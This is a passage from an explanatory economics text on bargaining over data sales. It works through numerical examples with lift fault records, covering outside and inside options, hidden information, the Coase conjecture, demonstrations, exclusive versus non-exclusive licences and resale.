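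If talks break down with probability p after each refusal, 1 − p replaces the discount factor. The same event ends the talks for both sides, so both have the same factor. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, therefore limits this reading of a discount rate to risk-neutral parties with equal rates. The lift companies' factors of 0.9 and 0.8 can't both be the chance that the same talks continue for another month. If that chance is 0.9 and neither company minds waiting, both factors are 0.9, and the price is 550 when rounds are very short.

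Attitudes to risk now determine the price, as patience did before. Suppose the seller is a small firm that values a gain by its square root, so it values an even chance of 400 or nothing the same as a certain 100. With very short rounds and a risk-neutral buyer, the price p maximises √(p − 300) × (800 − p). The result is 466.67, because the seller has more to fear than the buyer if the talks collapse and so accepts less.

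The deal also depends on what each side would have after a breakdown. Osborne shows that a better fallback always improves a party's deal, even if the fallback is much worse than the deal. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral and the buyer's fallback is a substitute dataset that gives it a net gain of 100. The buyer then gets this 100 plus half of the remaining 400, and the price falls from 550 to 500.

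Most data sales probably involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. The impatience reading suits a sale that will almost certainly go through but costs money every month until it does, while the breakdown reading suits one in which delay does little harm unless a specific event occurs. If both apply, Binmore and colleagues add the breakdown rate to each party's rate of loss. With a breakdown rate of 0.1 a month and no fallback for either side, the lift companies' total rates are 0.205 and 0.323, and the short-round price is 605.71. If the buyer had a fallback of 100, the price would fall to 586.79.

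All this assumes that the parties can't influence the risk of a breakdown. In Rasmusen's own model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an equal split. In the simplest example, the talks fail half of the time, but other assumptions about how toughness affects the risk can make the chance of failure arbitrarily small. A data seller that threatens to walk out in every meeting would be wrong to treat the risk as fixed.

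### Outside options

An *outside option* is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good. With very short rounds, the buyer of the lift records gains about 160. Suppose it finds a substitute dataset that is worth 450 to it and costs 350, a net gain of 100, and threatens to buy the substitute unless the seller lowers the price. The seller can ignore the threat because a buyer that walked out would give up a gain of about 160 for one of 100, so the price stays at 639.64.

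If the substitute costs only 200, it gives the buyer a net gain of 250, so the threat is credible. The seller then has to lower the price to 550, which also leaves the buyer 250. The seller need not go lower because the buyer has no better alternative. Under the *outside-option principle*, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining without it, and the party then gets exactly the value of the option.

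Muthoo illustrates the principle with a house that would sell for £60,000 if the owner had no other offer. A rival offer of £59,000 would not raise the price, but the buyer would have to match an offer above £60,000. Similarly, the seller of the lift records gains about 340 from the sale, so an alternative worth 300 to it changes nothing, while one worth 400 raises the price to 700. A second interested buyer is usually not an outside option for a data seller, because the seller can sell to both. If the two parties' alternatives add up to more than the surplus, as they would at 250 for the buyer and 300 for the seller, the parties should not trade.

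A common mistake is to give each side its outside option first and then divide what remains. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* criticises legal scholars for splitting the joint gain equally in this way when the parties' alternatives require them to leave the talks. In the lift-records sale, this method would give the buyer its 250 plus 32.1% of the other 250, for a price of 469.82 instead of 550. With the substitute worth 100, the price would be 571.71, although the substitute should have no effect. Reducing the buyer's value from 800 to 550 because a substitute is available is the same mistake. The formula should use the data's value compared with having neither dataset.

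The principle depends on when a party can leave. It holds if a party can leave only after refusing an offer, since the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. Osborne notes that several equilibria appear if a party can also leave right after the other side refuses its offer. Binmore and colleagues explain that the party can then present its offer as final, and that the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. They associate such exits with fast markets in which people make binding deals over the telephone. They also find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached very different conclusions about outside options.

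*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* casts doubt on the principle when the alternative is another trader inside the game. For example, a seller with no costs can trade with one of two buyers, who value the good at 500 and 100. If everybody is very patient, the principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 250. The paper confirms this for strategies that ignore past events except where they still affect the players' choices, but other subgame-perfect equilibria allow any price from 250 to 500. The principle is more reliable when the alternative has a fixed price, such as a substitute dataset in a catalogue.

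### Inside options

An *inside option* is what a party receives in each round while the negotiation continues. Unlike an outside option, it affects the price even when it is small. Suppose that during the talks the seller lets the buyer use a sample of the fault records, which is worth 10 a month to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. The trial ends when the buyer purchases the full records.

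The buyer now loses less by waiting, and the price settles where a short delay costs both sides the same. If the seller's gain is g, this means

0.105 × g = 0.223 × (500 − g) − 10.

With unrounded rates, g is 309.20 and the price is 609.20, about 30 lower than before. Yet if the talks went on forever, the whole stream of trial benefits would be worth only 10 / 0.223 = 45 to the buyer. An outside option worth 45 would not have changed the price, because the buyer would never give up a gain of 160 to take it. The buyer can use the trial while the talks continue, so its effect on the price doesn't depend on an empty threat.

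A seller should therefore keep free trials short or charge for them. If the buyer paid the full 10 a month, the benefit of delay would go to the seller, and the price would rise to 670.08. Muthoo adds that inside options stop mattering once one party has a sufficiently attractive outside option. For example, a buyer that can gain 250 elsewhere pays 550 for the records with or without the trial.

The trial has a definite effect on the price because its benefits are fixed. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies bargaining in which such benefits depend on what the parties do. Two parties bargain over a gain of 1 in every period from now on. After each refusal, they play a separate game that determines what they receive until the next offer. In one example, each party can cooperate or not. If both cooperate, they get 0.4 each, and if neither does, they get nothing.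 If only one cooperates, it loses 0.2 and the other gets 0.6.

In one equilibrium, the parties never cooperate before they reach an agreement. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the party that opens then gets Rubinstein's share of 52.6%. In another equilibrium, the opener cooperates alone whenever the other party has refused its offer. The other party gets 0.6 for that period and repays the opener's loss of 0.2 in its next proposal. If it didn't, the two would switch to the equilibrium without cooperation, which is worse for the other party. Refusing therefore brings the other party a net 0.4, so it can insist on better terms, and the opener's share falls to 31.6%. If the roles are reversed, the opener can get as much as 71.6%. As the discount factor approaches 1, any division that gives each party more than 30% becomes possible, and so do equilibria with long delays, even though both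 parties know everything about each other.

In Busch and Wen's second example, a party that cooperates alone loses 1.1 and the other gains 0.9. The other party could not compensate for the loss without ending up worse off, so nobody cooperates during the talks and the equilibrium is unique again. Payoffs that depend on the parties' actions can make the price indeterminate, but don't always.

Data negotiations can easily resemble the first example. The seller may decide each month whether to keep updating the buyer's sample, while the buyer decides whether to share its test results. Each can use these choices to reward or punish the other for the last offer, so Rubinstein's formula gives only one of many possible prices. Busch and Wen also prove that the division is unique if the parties have committed in advance to what they will do in each period without agreement, provided that agreeing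 is at least as good for them jointly as not agreeing. Two companies that want a predictable negotiation could therefore sign a separate contract for the trial before they discuss the price of the full records.

### Which way each change moves the price

The table starts from the short-round price of 639.6 and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, where rounds last a month.

| Change | Effect on the price | New price |
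|---|---|---|
| Seller's monthly factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | Up | 706.5 |
| Buyer's monthly factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | Down | 550.0 |
| Buyer's value rises by 100 | Up | 707.6 |
| Seller's reserve price rises by 100 | Up | 671.7 |
| Surplus shrinks by 5% a month | Down here, towards an equal split | 618.3 |
| Breakdown rate of 0.1 a month, no fallbacks | Down here, towards an equal split | 605.7 |
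| Buyer gets an outside option worth 100 | None | 639.6 |
| Buyer gets an outside option worth 250 | Down | 550.0 |
| Seller gets an outside option worth 300 | None | 639.6 |
| Seller gets an outside option worth 400 | Up | 700.0 |
| Buyer gets an inside option worth 10 a month | Down | 609.2 |
| Seller gets an inside option worth 10 a month | Up | 670.1 |
| Seller makes the first offer instead of the buyer | Up | 657.1 instead of 621.4 |

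When rounds are short, ageing and the risk of breakdown always move the price towards an equal split, so they would raise it if the seller were the less patient side. A seller in a weak position can also change what it offers. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics*, which models data sales with cooperative bargaining theory, finds that strong sellers are more likely to benefit from selling data on its own, while weaker ones gain from offering finished data products or non-exclusive contracts.

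A seller can easily count a buyer's eagerness twice. Suppose the lift companies are equally patient, with monthly factors of 0.9, so that the short-round price is 550. The seller then learns that the buyer badly wants the records. The price should rise to 600 if this means the records are worth 900 to the buyer, or to 639.64 if it means the buyer has a launch date and a monthly factor of 0.8. A seller that makes both changes because of the same news will ask for 707.56.

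To separate the buyer's value from its discount factor, the seller can ask how much the buyer would pay for immediate delivery if no later sale were possible. That amount is the value. The discount factor depends only on the fraction of its gain the buyer would lose by waiting. If one buyer has twice as much to gain as another and loses twice as much from a month's delay, both have the same discount factor. A launch date can affect both the value and the discount factor, since the records may be worth more before the launch than after it. The seller should then set the value at what the records are worth today and use the discount factor only for the decline from there.

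## Bargaining when value or limits are hidden

If the seller asks what the records are worth, the buyer has good reason to understate their value. When the seller makes the first offer and the price is 657.14, a buyer that convincingly understates its value by 100 saves about 71. The seller likewise gains by overstating its costs, and each side gains by seeming more patient than it is. So far the model has ruled out such misrepresentation by assuming that both companies know v, c and the two discount factors.

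Immediate agreement depends on that assumption. The seller can be sure the buyer will accept 657.14 only because it can calculate the highest price the buyer would accept rather than wait. If the records might be worth only 500 to the buyer, the seller can no longer be sure, and it would learn something from a refusal. In his 1982 paper, Rubinstein described a case in which one party doesn't know the other's cost of bargaining. He expected that the first party would try to infer that cost from the other's behaviour, that the other might bluff to appear stronger than it is, and that the talks would probably last more than one round.

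### Sorting buyers by delay

Suppose both companies know the seller's reserve price is 300, but only the buyer knows what the records are worth to it. The seller thinks the value is 800 with probability 0.45 and 500 otherwise. Both discount factors are 0.8. To keep the calculation short, assume there are two rounds and only the seller makes offers.

If the seller asks for 500 at once, the buyer accepts whatever its value is, and the seller gains 200. The seller could also start higher and come down to 500 in the second round. A high-value buyer that waits for the lower price gains 300 a round later, which is worth 0.8 × 300 = 240 now. It therefore accepts an opening price p if 800 − p is at least 240, which means any price up to 560. A low-value buyer refuses 560 because it would lose 60. The seller's expected gain is

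0.45 × 260 + 0.55 × 0.8 × 200 = 117 + 88 = 205.

The seller does not benefit from opening above 560. In equilibrium, a high-value buyer accepts such a price only some of the time, and the seller's expected gain is at most 188. If a high-value buyer always accepted, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a low value and lower the price to 500, so the buyer would do better to refuse. If a high-value buyer always refused, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal and would ask for 800 in the second round, so the buyer would do better to accept.

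The seller would do best with a single offer of 800 that it could never lower. It would sell with probability 0.45 and gain 500, an expected gain of 225. In all three plans, the gains and losses add up to 335, the expected surplus from an immediate sale:

| Seller's plan | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at once | 200 | 135 | 0 |
| 560, then 500 | 205 | 108 | 22 |
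| 800, binding | 225 | 0 | 110 |

In the middle plan, the seller uses delay to tell high-value buyers from low-value ones. A buyer can claim that the records are worth only 500 to it whether or not this is true, so the seller should ignore the claim. Waiting for the price of 500 is more informative, because it costs a high-value buyer a fifth of its gain of 300 but costs nothing to a low-value buyer, which has no gain at that price. Economists call this *screening*: the uninformed side makes offers that different buyers answer differently. Screening is expensive here because it destroys 22 of the surplus to gain the seller 5.

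The binding offer is the hardest to carry out. Once the buyer has refused 800, the seller knows that it can still gain 200 by asking for 500, so its threat never to lower the price is not credible, and subgame perfection rules it out. In their survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) report that a seller who can commit can do no better than to set one price and never haggle. They also solve the version of the game that has no last round, and with the numbers used here their solution gives the same two prices, 560 and then 500.

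### Why faster offers help the buyer

Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power if it could change its price frequently, because customers would wait for the next reduction. This prediction, known as the *Coase conjecture*, implies that frequent price changes hurt the seller, even though they might seem to raise its earnings by letting it sort buyers more finely.

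In the example, the opening price is 800 − 300δ, where δ is the common discount factor. The price is 560 with monthly offers, 532 with offers every half month, and 507 with offers every three days. At three days, the seller's expected gain falls to 200.6, barely more than it would get by asking for 500 straight away. The seller competes with its own later offers, and the sooner they come, the less a high-value buyer will pay to avoid waiting.

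The effect is strong even when the seller is nearly certain of a high value. A seller completely sure that the records are worth 800 could ask for that price and get it. If it is only 99% sure, makes an offer every three days and can keep making offers indefinitely, the formula that Ausubel and colleagues give has it opening at about 549 and coming down to 500 within nine offers.

The conjecture holds when the lowest value the buyer might have exceeds the seller's reserve price by some minimum amount, here 200. Ausubel and colleagues acknowledge that it implies hidden value explains very little delay if offers can follow each other quickly and the parties are about equally patient. Yet real negotiations often last for months. Perhaps sellers can commit to a price more firmly than the theory allows. For example, a data company that negotiates with many customers may refuse a discount today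 because later customers would hear of it.

### When the buyer makes offers too

In an alternating-offers game, the buyer's offers can also reveal or disguise its value, and this creates many equilibria. If the buyer makes an unexpected offer, the seller may conclude that the buyer is eager and insist on a high price. Fear of this response can keep the buyer to almost any pattern of offers, so economists add assumptions about what a party may reasonably infer from an unexpected offer.

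Ausubel and Deneckere proposed a rule for the seller's beliefs in 1998. Roughly, the seller must assume that an unexpected offer comes from a low-value buyer unless a high-value buyer would do equally well by making it. This rule almost always leaves one equilibrium. With both discount factors at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the seller opens by asking for 435.26. A high-value buyer accepts. A low-value buyer refuses and offers 394.74, the price it would offer if the seller knew its value, and the seller accepts.

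If the seller had known that the records were worth 800 to the buyer, it would have received 563.16. The high-value buyer pays 128 less because the seller might mistake it for a low-value buyer. When the seller starts out more optimistic, the talks can last longer, and the buyer makes offers it knows the seller will refuse until the seller has lowered its price enough.

Delay doesn't fall steadily as the informed buyer makes more of the offers. Ausubel and colleagues find that a sale usually takes longer when the two sides alternate offers than when only the seller makes them. If only the buyer makes offers, there is no delay. The buyer offers 300 whatever the records are worth to it, and the seller accepts but gains nothing.

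### Hidden patience

A buyer may instead hide how urgently it needs the data. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied alternating offers in which one party has one of two possible time preferences and the other doesn't know which. Under his restrictions on what the uninformed party may infer, there is typically one equilibrium, which depends on that party's initial beliefs.

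For the lift records, suppose the buyer's discount factor is either 0.8 (impatient) or 0.9 (patient), while the seller's is 0.9 and the records are worth 800 for certain. If the seller made the first offer and knew the buyer's type, it would ask for 657.14 from the impatient buyer and 563.16 from the patient one. If the seller doesn't know the type but thinks the buyer is probably patient, it asks for 563.16 and either type accepts. If it thinks the buyer is probably impatient, it asks for more. The impatient buyer accepts, while the patient one refuses and makes a lower counteroffer, which the seller accepts. An impatient buyer therefore pays less if the seller believes it is patient, and it loses this advantage if it mentions its launch date in the first meeting.

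Hidden patience is in one respect less harmful than hidden value. If both companies know that c is 300 and v is 800, they could agree in advance on any price between the two and lose nothing, even if they don't know each other's deadlines.

### Trades that no procedure can save

In the screening example, the records were worth at least 500 to the buyer and the seller needed only 300, so a fixed price of 400 would always have led to an immediate sale. Often, though, the parties can't be sure that a surplus exists. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The theorem covers any system of offers, auctions or mediation, provided that the two sides' limits are statistically independent, each could lie anywhere in some range, and both parties are risk-neutral.

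Ausubel and colleagues' proof shows where the shortfall comes from. One way to give both sides a reason to be honest is to give each the whole surplus. The buyer would pay only the seller's reserve price, c, and the seller would receive the buyer's full value, v, so neither could gain by misstating its own limit. But the sale creates the surplus only once, so every trade would leave a shortfall of v − c. Participation fees could cover it, but a seller with a high reserve price or a buyer with a low value expects to gain little and would refuse to pay enough. Every other procedure that always produces the right trades has the same shortfall.

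Suppose c and v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000. The best possible procedure then achieves 84% of the potential gains, and the two sides trade only if the surplus exceeds 250. A simple sealed-bid rule reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the seller names 2c/3 + 250 and the buyer names 2v/3 + 83.33. A seller with a reserve price of 300 therefore names 450. A buyer that values the data at 800 names 616.67, and they trade at 533.33. A buyer that values the data at 500 names 416.67, so there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from a price of 400.

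The two companies would find it hard to stop there, because anyone who knows the equilibrium can work out c and v from the bids and see that a surplus of 200 remains. If the companies expect to resume talks, they have less reason to bid as the rule assumes. In a negotiation without such a rule, gains are lost through delay as well as missed sales. *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1987) analyses alternating offers in which both sides hide their limits, and finds that a stronger party is still more likely to capture the gains.

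### When talking also costs money

With discounting alone, a buyer with little to gain has no reason to walk out, because it can wait for a better price at no expense. Negotiators' salaries and lawyers' fees give it a reason to leave. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) combines discounting with such expenses in a game where the buyer's value is hidden and either side may wait before making a counteroffer.

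If the surplus is large, the buyer accepts the seller's first offer. If it is moderate, the buyer waits long enough to prove that the data has limited value to it, then makes an offer that the seller accepts. If it is small, the buyer leaves at once because the fees for waiting that long would exceed its share of the surplus.

Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600, and both sides pay the same fees, which are large relative to the loss from discounting. The seller asks for a gain of 200. The buyer accepts if the surplus is above 400, waits and then offers half the surplus if it is between 200 and 400, and leaves if it is below 200. Each outcome occurs about a third of the time. The parties lose 22.2% of the potential gains in total, slightly more than the 18.7% they would lose through delay if there were no fees.

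A buyer that waits can show it has less to gain, but only because of discounting. A buyer with more to gain loses more from each month's delay, so it won't wait as long. If delay costs only fees, which are the same for every buyer, trade takes place immediately or not at all. High fees can help a seller by making its threat to leave after one refusal credible. If it pays an expensive agent by the hour, for example, continuing would cost more than it could expect to gain.

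Cramton's results don't follow the Coase conjecture, because in his game the seller can't improve its offer while the buyer is deciding how long to wait. Cramton concedes that this assumption is unreasonable, but suggests that a seller may keep to its offer to protect a reputation for toughness. For a data sale, the choice between the two models depends on whether the buyer expects the seller to lower its price without being asked. If the buyer expects this, it loses little by waiting, and the seller has little bargaining power.

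### What neither side knows about data

A company that buys fault records to improve a model may not know how much they will help until it has trained the model on them, whereas a buyer of machinery usually knows what the machine will do for it. The seller often knows even less, since it has never seen the buyer's model or other data. Both companies are then uncertain about what the records are worth to the buyer, which is different from one company knowing the value and keeping it secret.

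Uncertainty does not delay agreement when both companies share it. Suppose again that the records are worth 800 with probability 0.45 and 500 otherwise, but neither company knows which. A risk-neutral buyer values them at the average, 635. If only the seller makes offers, it can ask for 635 and gain 335. The same seller could expect only 205 when the buyer knew the value, because the buyer then had private information.

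A seller may also know more than the buyer about quality, such as how many faults its technicians failed to record. George Akerlof's work on used cars is the standard account of this problem. Owners of good cars demand more than owners of bad ones, and this can destroy the market. Suppose reserve prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 and each item is worth 1.5 times its seller's reserve price to the buyer. At a price of 600, only sellers with reserve prices below 600 will sell, and their items are worth 450 to the buyer on average. The buyer would also lose on average at every other price, so there is no trade, even though every sale would create a gain. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other bargaining procedure would lead to trade.

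Data sellers probably face a milder version of the Akerlof problem. Unlike someone who sells a car, the lift company can go on using its records after selling them, so its reserve price doesn't necessarily rise with their quality. If the reserve price is 300 for both good and bad records, a buyer that expects an average value of 450 can offer 400, and both kinds of seller will accept. The Akerlof problem returns if better records would also help the buyer compete with the seller, because the reserve price then rises with quality.

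A buyer could reduce its uncertainty by inspecting the records, but once it had examined all eight years and kept a copy, it would gain nothing more by paying for them (the verification paradox). A confidentiality agreement helps only if the seller can detect a breach, which is difficult once the records have been used to train a model.

Sellers therefore have to reveal something less than the full data. They can provide a sample, but the buyer should choose it at random, since the seller might otherwise show only the best months. They can also run the buyer's test on their own computers and release only the score. Some schemes for trading features let the parties learn the performance gain while they bargain. Each method leaves some uncertainty, and a small sample may be a poor guide to how the full dataset would affect a model's performance.

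### When a demonstration pays

*Bargaining over Data* (Ray, Menon and Mookerjee, 2020) studies when a seller should offer a demonstration if both sides are uncertain of the data's value. The model uses generalised Nash bargaining, not alternating offers, so it has no rounds in which a buyer could show how much it values the data by waiting. This is reasonable when both sides share the uncertainty, but the results don't carry over to a buyer that already knows its value.

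A demonstration can help the seller when the buyer underestimates the data. If the lift company's customer thinks the records are worth 250, it won't pay the reserve price of 300, but a test that shows they are worth 800 leads to a sale. Ray and colleagues also find that a demonstration can help the seller even if the buyer's estimate is right on average, provided that the buyer has a moderately good outside option.

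A simpler calculation, based on the outside-option principle, gives the same pattern. Suppose the records are equally likely to be worth 800 or 500, and neither company knows which. The two are equally patient and rounds are very short, so they split the surplus equally unless the buyer's alternative is worth more to it than half the surplus. The demonstration costs nothing and shows both companies what the records are worth.

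| Buyer's net gain from its alternative | Seller's expected gain without a demonstration | With a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 175 |
| 150 | 175 | 150 |
| 200 | 150 | 125 |
| 250 | 100 | 125 |
| 350 | 0 | 75 |

If the buyer has no alternative, the seller gets half of the surplus with or without a demonstration, so the demonstration doesn't change the seller's average gain. If the alternative is worth 150, the demonstration hurts the seller. Without it, the expected surplus is 350, and the buyer's half, 175, is already more than the alternative is worth. After a bad result, the surplus is only 200, and the seller has to give the buyer 150 of it. If the alternative is worth 250, the seller must match it to sell without a demonstration and keeps only 100. With a demonstration, the seller keeps 250 of the 500 surplus after a good result and loses the sale after a bad one, for an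 average of 125. In this example, a demonstration benefits the seller when the alternative is worth between 225 and 500.

Ray and colleagues find that when demonstrations are costly, as they usually are, the seller may do best to reveal only part of the information. They also find that demonstrations can, up to a point, offset cannibalization, the damage a sale does to the seller's other business.

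The seller should insist on seeing the test result. If the buyer keeps the score to itself, the uncertainty both companies shared becomes the buyer's private information. In the earlier example, where only the seller makes offers, the seller's expected gain would then drop from 335 to 205. If both companies could see the result, the expected gain would stay at 335, because the seller could ask for 800 or 500 depending on the score.

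## Selling the same data to several buyers

The lift company can sell its fault records to a second customer without taking anything away from the first, so economists call data a *non-rival good*. *How to Price Data* (Kulkarni, Shahkar and Mehta, 2026) compares a dataset with a plot of land, using an example in which one buyer has $1 to spend and another has $2. If the land can be divided, supply equals demand at a price of $3 for the whole plot, and the buyers get one third and two thirds of it. A dataset brings in $3 at that price too, but it also brings in $3 at a price of $2, because the first buyer then takes half of the data and the second takes all of it. The seller can make as many copies as it likes, so supply is not fixed, and setting it equal to demand does not determine the price.

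### One exclusive licence or two ordinary ones

Suppose that extra copies cost nothing, the seller's reserve price is zero, and the seller and each buyer split their surplus equally. Two rival lift-service companies each value the records at 800 if the other doesn't have them and at 500 if both do. An exclusive licence earns the seller 400, while two non-exclusive licences earn 250 each, or 500 in total. If the records are worth only 350 to each company when both have them, two licences earn 350 in total, and the seller does better with an exclusive licence.

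| Value to each buyer if both have the data | Seller's income from one exclusive licence | Seller's income from two licences | Total value created, one licence or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 800 | 800 or 1,600 |
| 500 | 400 | 500 | 800 or 1,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 or 800 |
| 350 | 400 | 350 | 800 or 700 |

The seller should therefore estimate whether the data keeps more than half of its value to a buyer when other buyers have it too. This depends more on how the buyers use the data than on the data itself. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) point out in *Data sales and data dilution* that people with umbrellas do not compete with each other, so a weather forecast is as useful to each of them when everybody has it. If a trader found a profitable strategy based on the same weather data, the strategy would lose value as other traders adopted it.

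Under a non-exclusive licence, the seller can serve both companies, so B is not an outside option. B affects A's price only by reducing what the records are worth to A.

Under an exclusive licence, the seller must choose between A and B, so a deal with B is an alternative to a deal with A. By the outside-option principle, this alternative raises A's price only if it would bring the seller more than 400. If B makes a firm offer of 600, A has to match it. The seller then earns 600, compared with 500 from two licences, even though two licences would create more total value. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* also identifies conditions under which sellers prefer exclusive contracts that reduce total value. Competition for the only licence is one way this can happen.

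### A seller that cannot promise to stop

An exclusive licence is worth 800 to A only if A believes that the seller won't supply B later. If shared data is worth 350 to each company, then once A has paid, the seller can earn another 175 by selling to B at no extra cost. A foresees this and pays 175 instead of 400. The seller earns 350 from the two sales, 50 less than if it could commit to selling only to A. When shared data is worth 500 to each company, the seller loses nothing by being unable to commit, because it wants to sell to both anyway.

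A contract could discourage a second sale. If the seller owed A a refund of 200 for any second sale, it would lose 25 by selling to B. But A would have to find out about the sale and prove it. Liu and colleagues note that a seller can rename a dataset, combine its variables or add a little noise, leaving it equally useful but hard to identify as the same product. If the seller has promised many buyers to limit the number of copies, each buyer may also wait for another to pay for the lawsuit.

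Their model has one data seller and many competing firms, and each copy sold lowers every holder's profit from the data. The seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, without bargaining. If it could make a binding promise to limit sales, it would supply only half of the firms. Without that promise, it keeps selling until nearly all of them have the data, and the price falls towards zero. In the last section, a high-value buyer refused to pay much because it could wait for a lower price. Here, each further sale also makes the data less valuable to the earlier buyers.

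The loss can be large. If all parties have a discount factor of 0.9 per period, Liu and colleagues' formulas imply that in each period the seller supplies 24% of the remaining firms and the price falls by 24%. The first buyers pay 32% of what the data would be worth to them if sales stopped there, and the seller earns 48% of what it would with a binding promise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first buyers pay 10% and the seller earns 18%, because patient buyers care more about the later years, when many rivals will have the data.

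In the model, subscriptions solve the problem. A subscriber pays in each period for the advantage it has in that period, so it doesn't need to trust the seller about later periods. A seller that signs up more customers next year has to charge everyone less that year, so it chooses to limit the number. However, a subscription service costs money to run and brings in revenue more slowly. These drawbacks matter most to a seller that is short of cash, has few potential customers or holds data that ages quickly.

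Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with 3,206 products on Datarade, an online data marketplace. Sellers offered 81% of the products under a licence with monthly or yearly payments and 64% for a one-off payment, and many offered both. Sellers with two rounds of venture funding were 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer a one-off purchase than those with one round. One-off purchase was 17 percentage points more common for the data that aged fastest. These are correlations, and buyers may prefer a subscription because they want updates. Liu and colleagues excluded products with daily updates when they tested the effect of ageing, which reduces that problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

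A subscription protects the seller only if the buyer needs continued access to the data. A company that has trained a model on the fault records can cancel and keep using the model, unless the licence requires it to stop when the subscription ends.

### When buyers can resell

Liu and colleagues assume that buyers don't resell, since most data contracts forbid it. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) instead assumes that anyone who has the information can sell it to anyone who doesn't. Pairs meet at random, and each pair that trades splits the gain from trading now instead of later. The buyers don't compete, so the information's value to each of them doesn't depend on how many others have it.

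Suppose the data is worth 500 each to A and B. If resale were impossible, the seller would earn 250 from each. With resale, A can also sell the data to B once it has bought it. If B leaves a meeting without a deal, the seller risks losing the sale to A, while B loses only a little time. If each pair meets once a month on average and future gains are discounted at a rate of 0.1 a month, B pays 42. If they meet ten times a month, B pays 5. The price falls almost as if the two sellers were bidding against each other, even though B never meets both at once.

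This also reduces the first price. A and B would each rather wait and buy second, so in one equilibrium the seller earns almost nothing from either. The seller can do better by refusing to deal with B until A has bought. A then gains nothing by waiting and pays 250. The refusal is credible because the seller and B are jointly better off waiting. If they wait, the seller gets 250 from A, and B later gets information worth 500 for almost nothing, which adds up to more than the 500 they could share by trading now.

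Ali and colleagues prove that when buyers can resell the data, the seller can earn no more than its share from a single buyer, provided that behaviour depends only on who currently has the information and meetings are very frequent. With ten buyers, the seller would earn at most 250, compared with 2,500 if nobody could resell.

Their remedy is to collect money before releasing anything. With two buyers, it works as follows:

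1. The seller lets one buyer, whichever it meets first, make a payment and gives it nothing in return.
2. The seller then sells the information to the other buyer, which has no alternative source and pays 250.
3. The buyer that prepaid now has two possible suppliers and gets the information for almost nothing.

Prepaying saves a buyer the 250 it would otherwise owe in step 2. Only one of the two buyers can prepay, so they compete for the place, and the seller can charge close to 250 for it. The seller earns 500 in all, as much as it would if resale were impossible. With ten buyers, nine prepay and the tenth buys the information. The seller has no reason to release the information early, because nobody would prepay after that.

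Under this scheme, buyers pay for the prospect of cheap resale. Corporate buyers would probably prefer a contract, because the scheme requires them to pay without getting anything directly in return and to trust that everyone else will follow the same plan. They must also know how many others have paid, for which the paper suggests a public blockchain.

Competition between buyers changes the incentive to resell. The rivals in the earlier example each value the records at 800 alone and 500 shared. If only A has the records and the original seller can't supply B, A loses 300 by reselling, so it won't sell B a copy for less than that. If shared records were worth only 350 to each, A would lose 450 by reselling and B would pay at most 350, so A would keep them to itself. But if A expects the original seller to supply B anyway, it will lose its advantage whether or not it resells, so it might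 as well sell B a copy.

### Threatening to sell to a rival

A seller with two competing customers can also turn their rivalry to its advantage. Dubus, Bounie and Waelbroeck (2020), in *Market for Information and Selling Mechanisms*, study an intermediary that collects consumer data and sells it to two firms, which use it to charge different customers different prices. They compare three ways of selling, which differ in what happens if the first firm refuses:

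- After a take-it-or-leave-it offer, neither firm gets the data.
- In sequential bargaining, the intermediary turns to the second firm with an equivalent offer, and so on until one of them buys.
- In their auction, the intermediary arranges the lots so that a firm that declines to bid would face a rival with all the data.

Suppose a firm earns 1,000 if neither has the data and 1,800 if it alone has them. It earns 700 if its rival has bought an equivalent selection and 600 if its rival has everything. The most it would pay is then 800 after a take-it-or-leave-it offer, 1,100 in sequential bargaining and 1,200 in the auction. The buyer's value v in the price formula therefore depends on what the seller will do after a refusal. (Sequential bargaining in this paper is not Rubinstein's procedure, since only the intermediary makes offers and nobody loses anything by waiting.)

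When the intermediary supplies only one firm, it identifies only the customers whose tastes are closest to that firm's product, about 43% of the total. Information about the rest would lead the firm to cut prices for its rival's customers, and the rival's response would reduce the profit that the data brings.

How the selling method affects the amount of data collected is less certain, because the results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2020 draft, the intermediary collects the most data under sequential bargaining, less with auctions and the least with take-it-or-leave-it offers, the only method under which it sells to both firms. A later draft, *Collecting and Selling Consumer Information* (Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck, 2022), finds that the intermediary also sells to both firms under sequential bargaining, and that it collects the least data with posted prices. The article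 that Bounie and colleagues published under the same title in December 2025 finds that the intermediary collects more data with take-it-or-leave-it offers than with auctions, which reverses the 2020 order. Consumers still get better terms with take-it-or-leave-it offers, but they have less privacy. The published result should replace the earlier rankings, though the logic of the threat doesn't depend on them.

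### A seller that competes with its buyer

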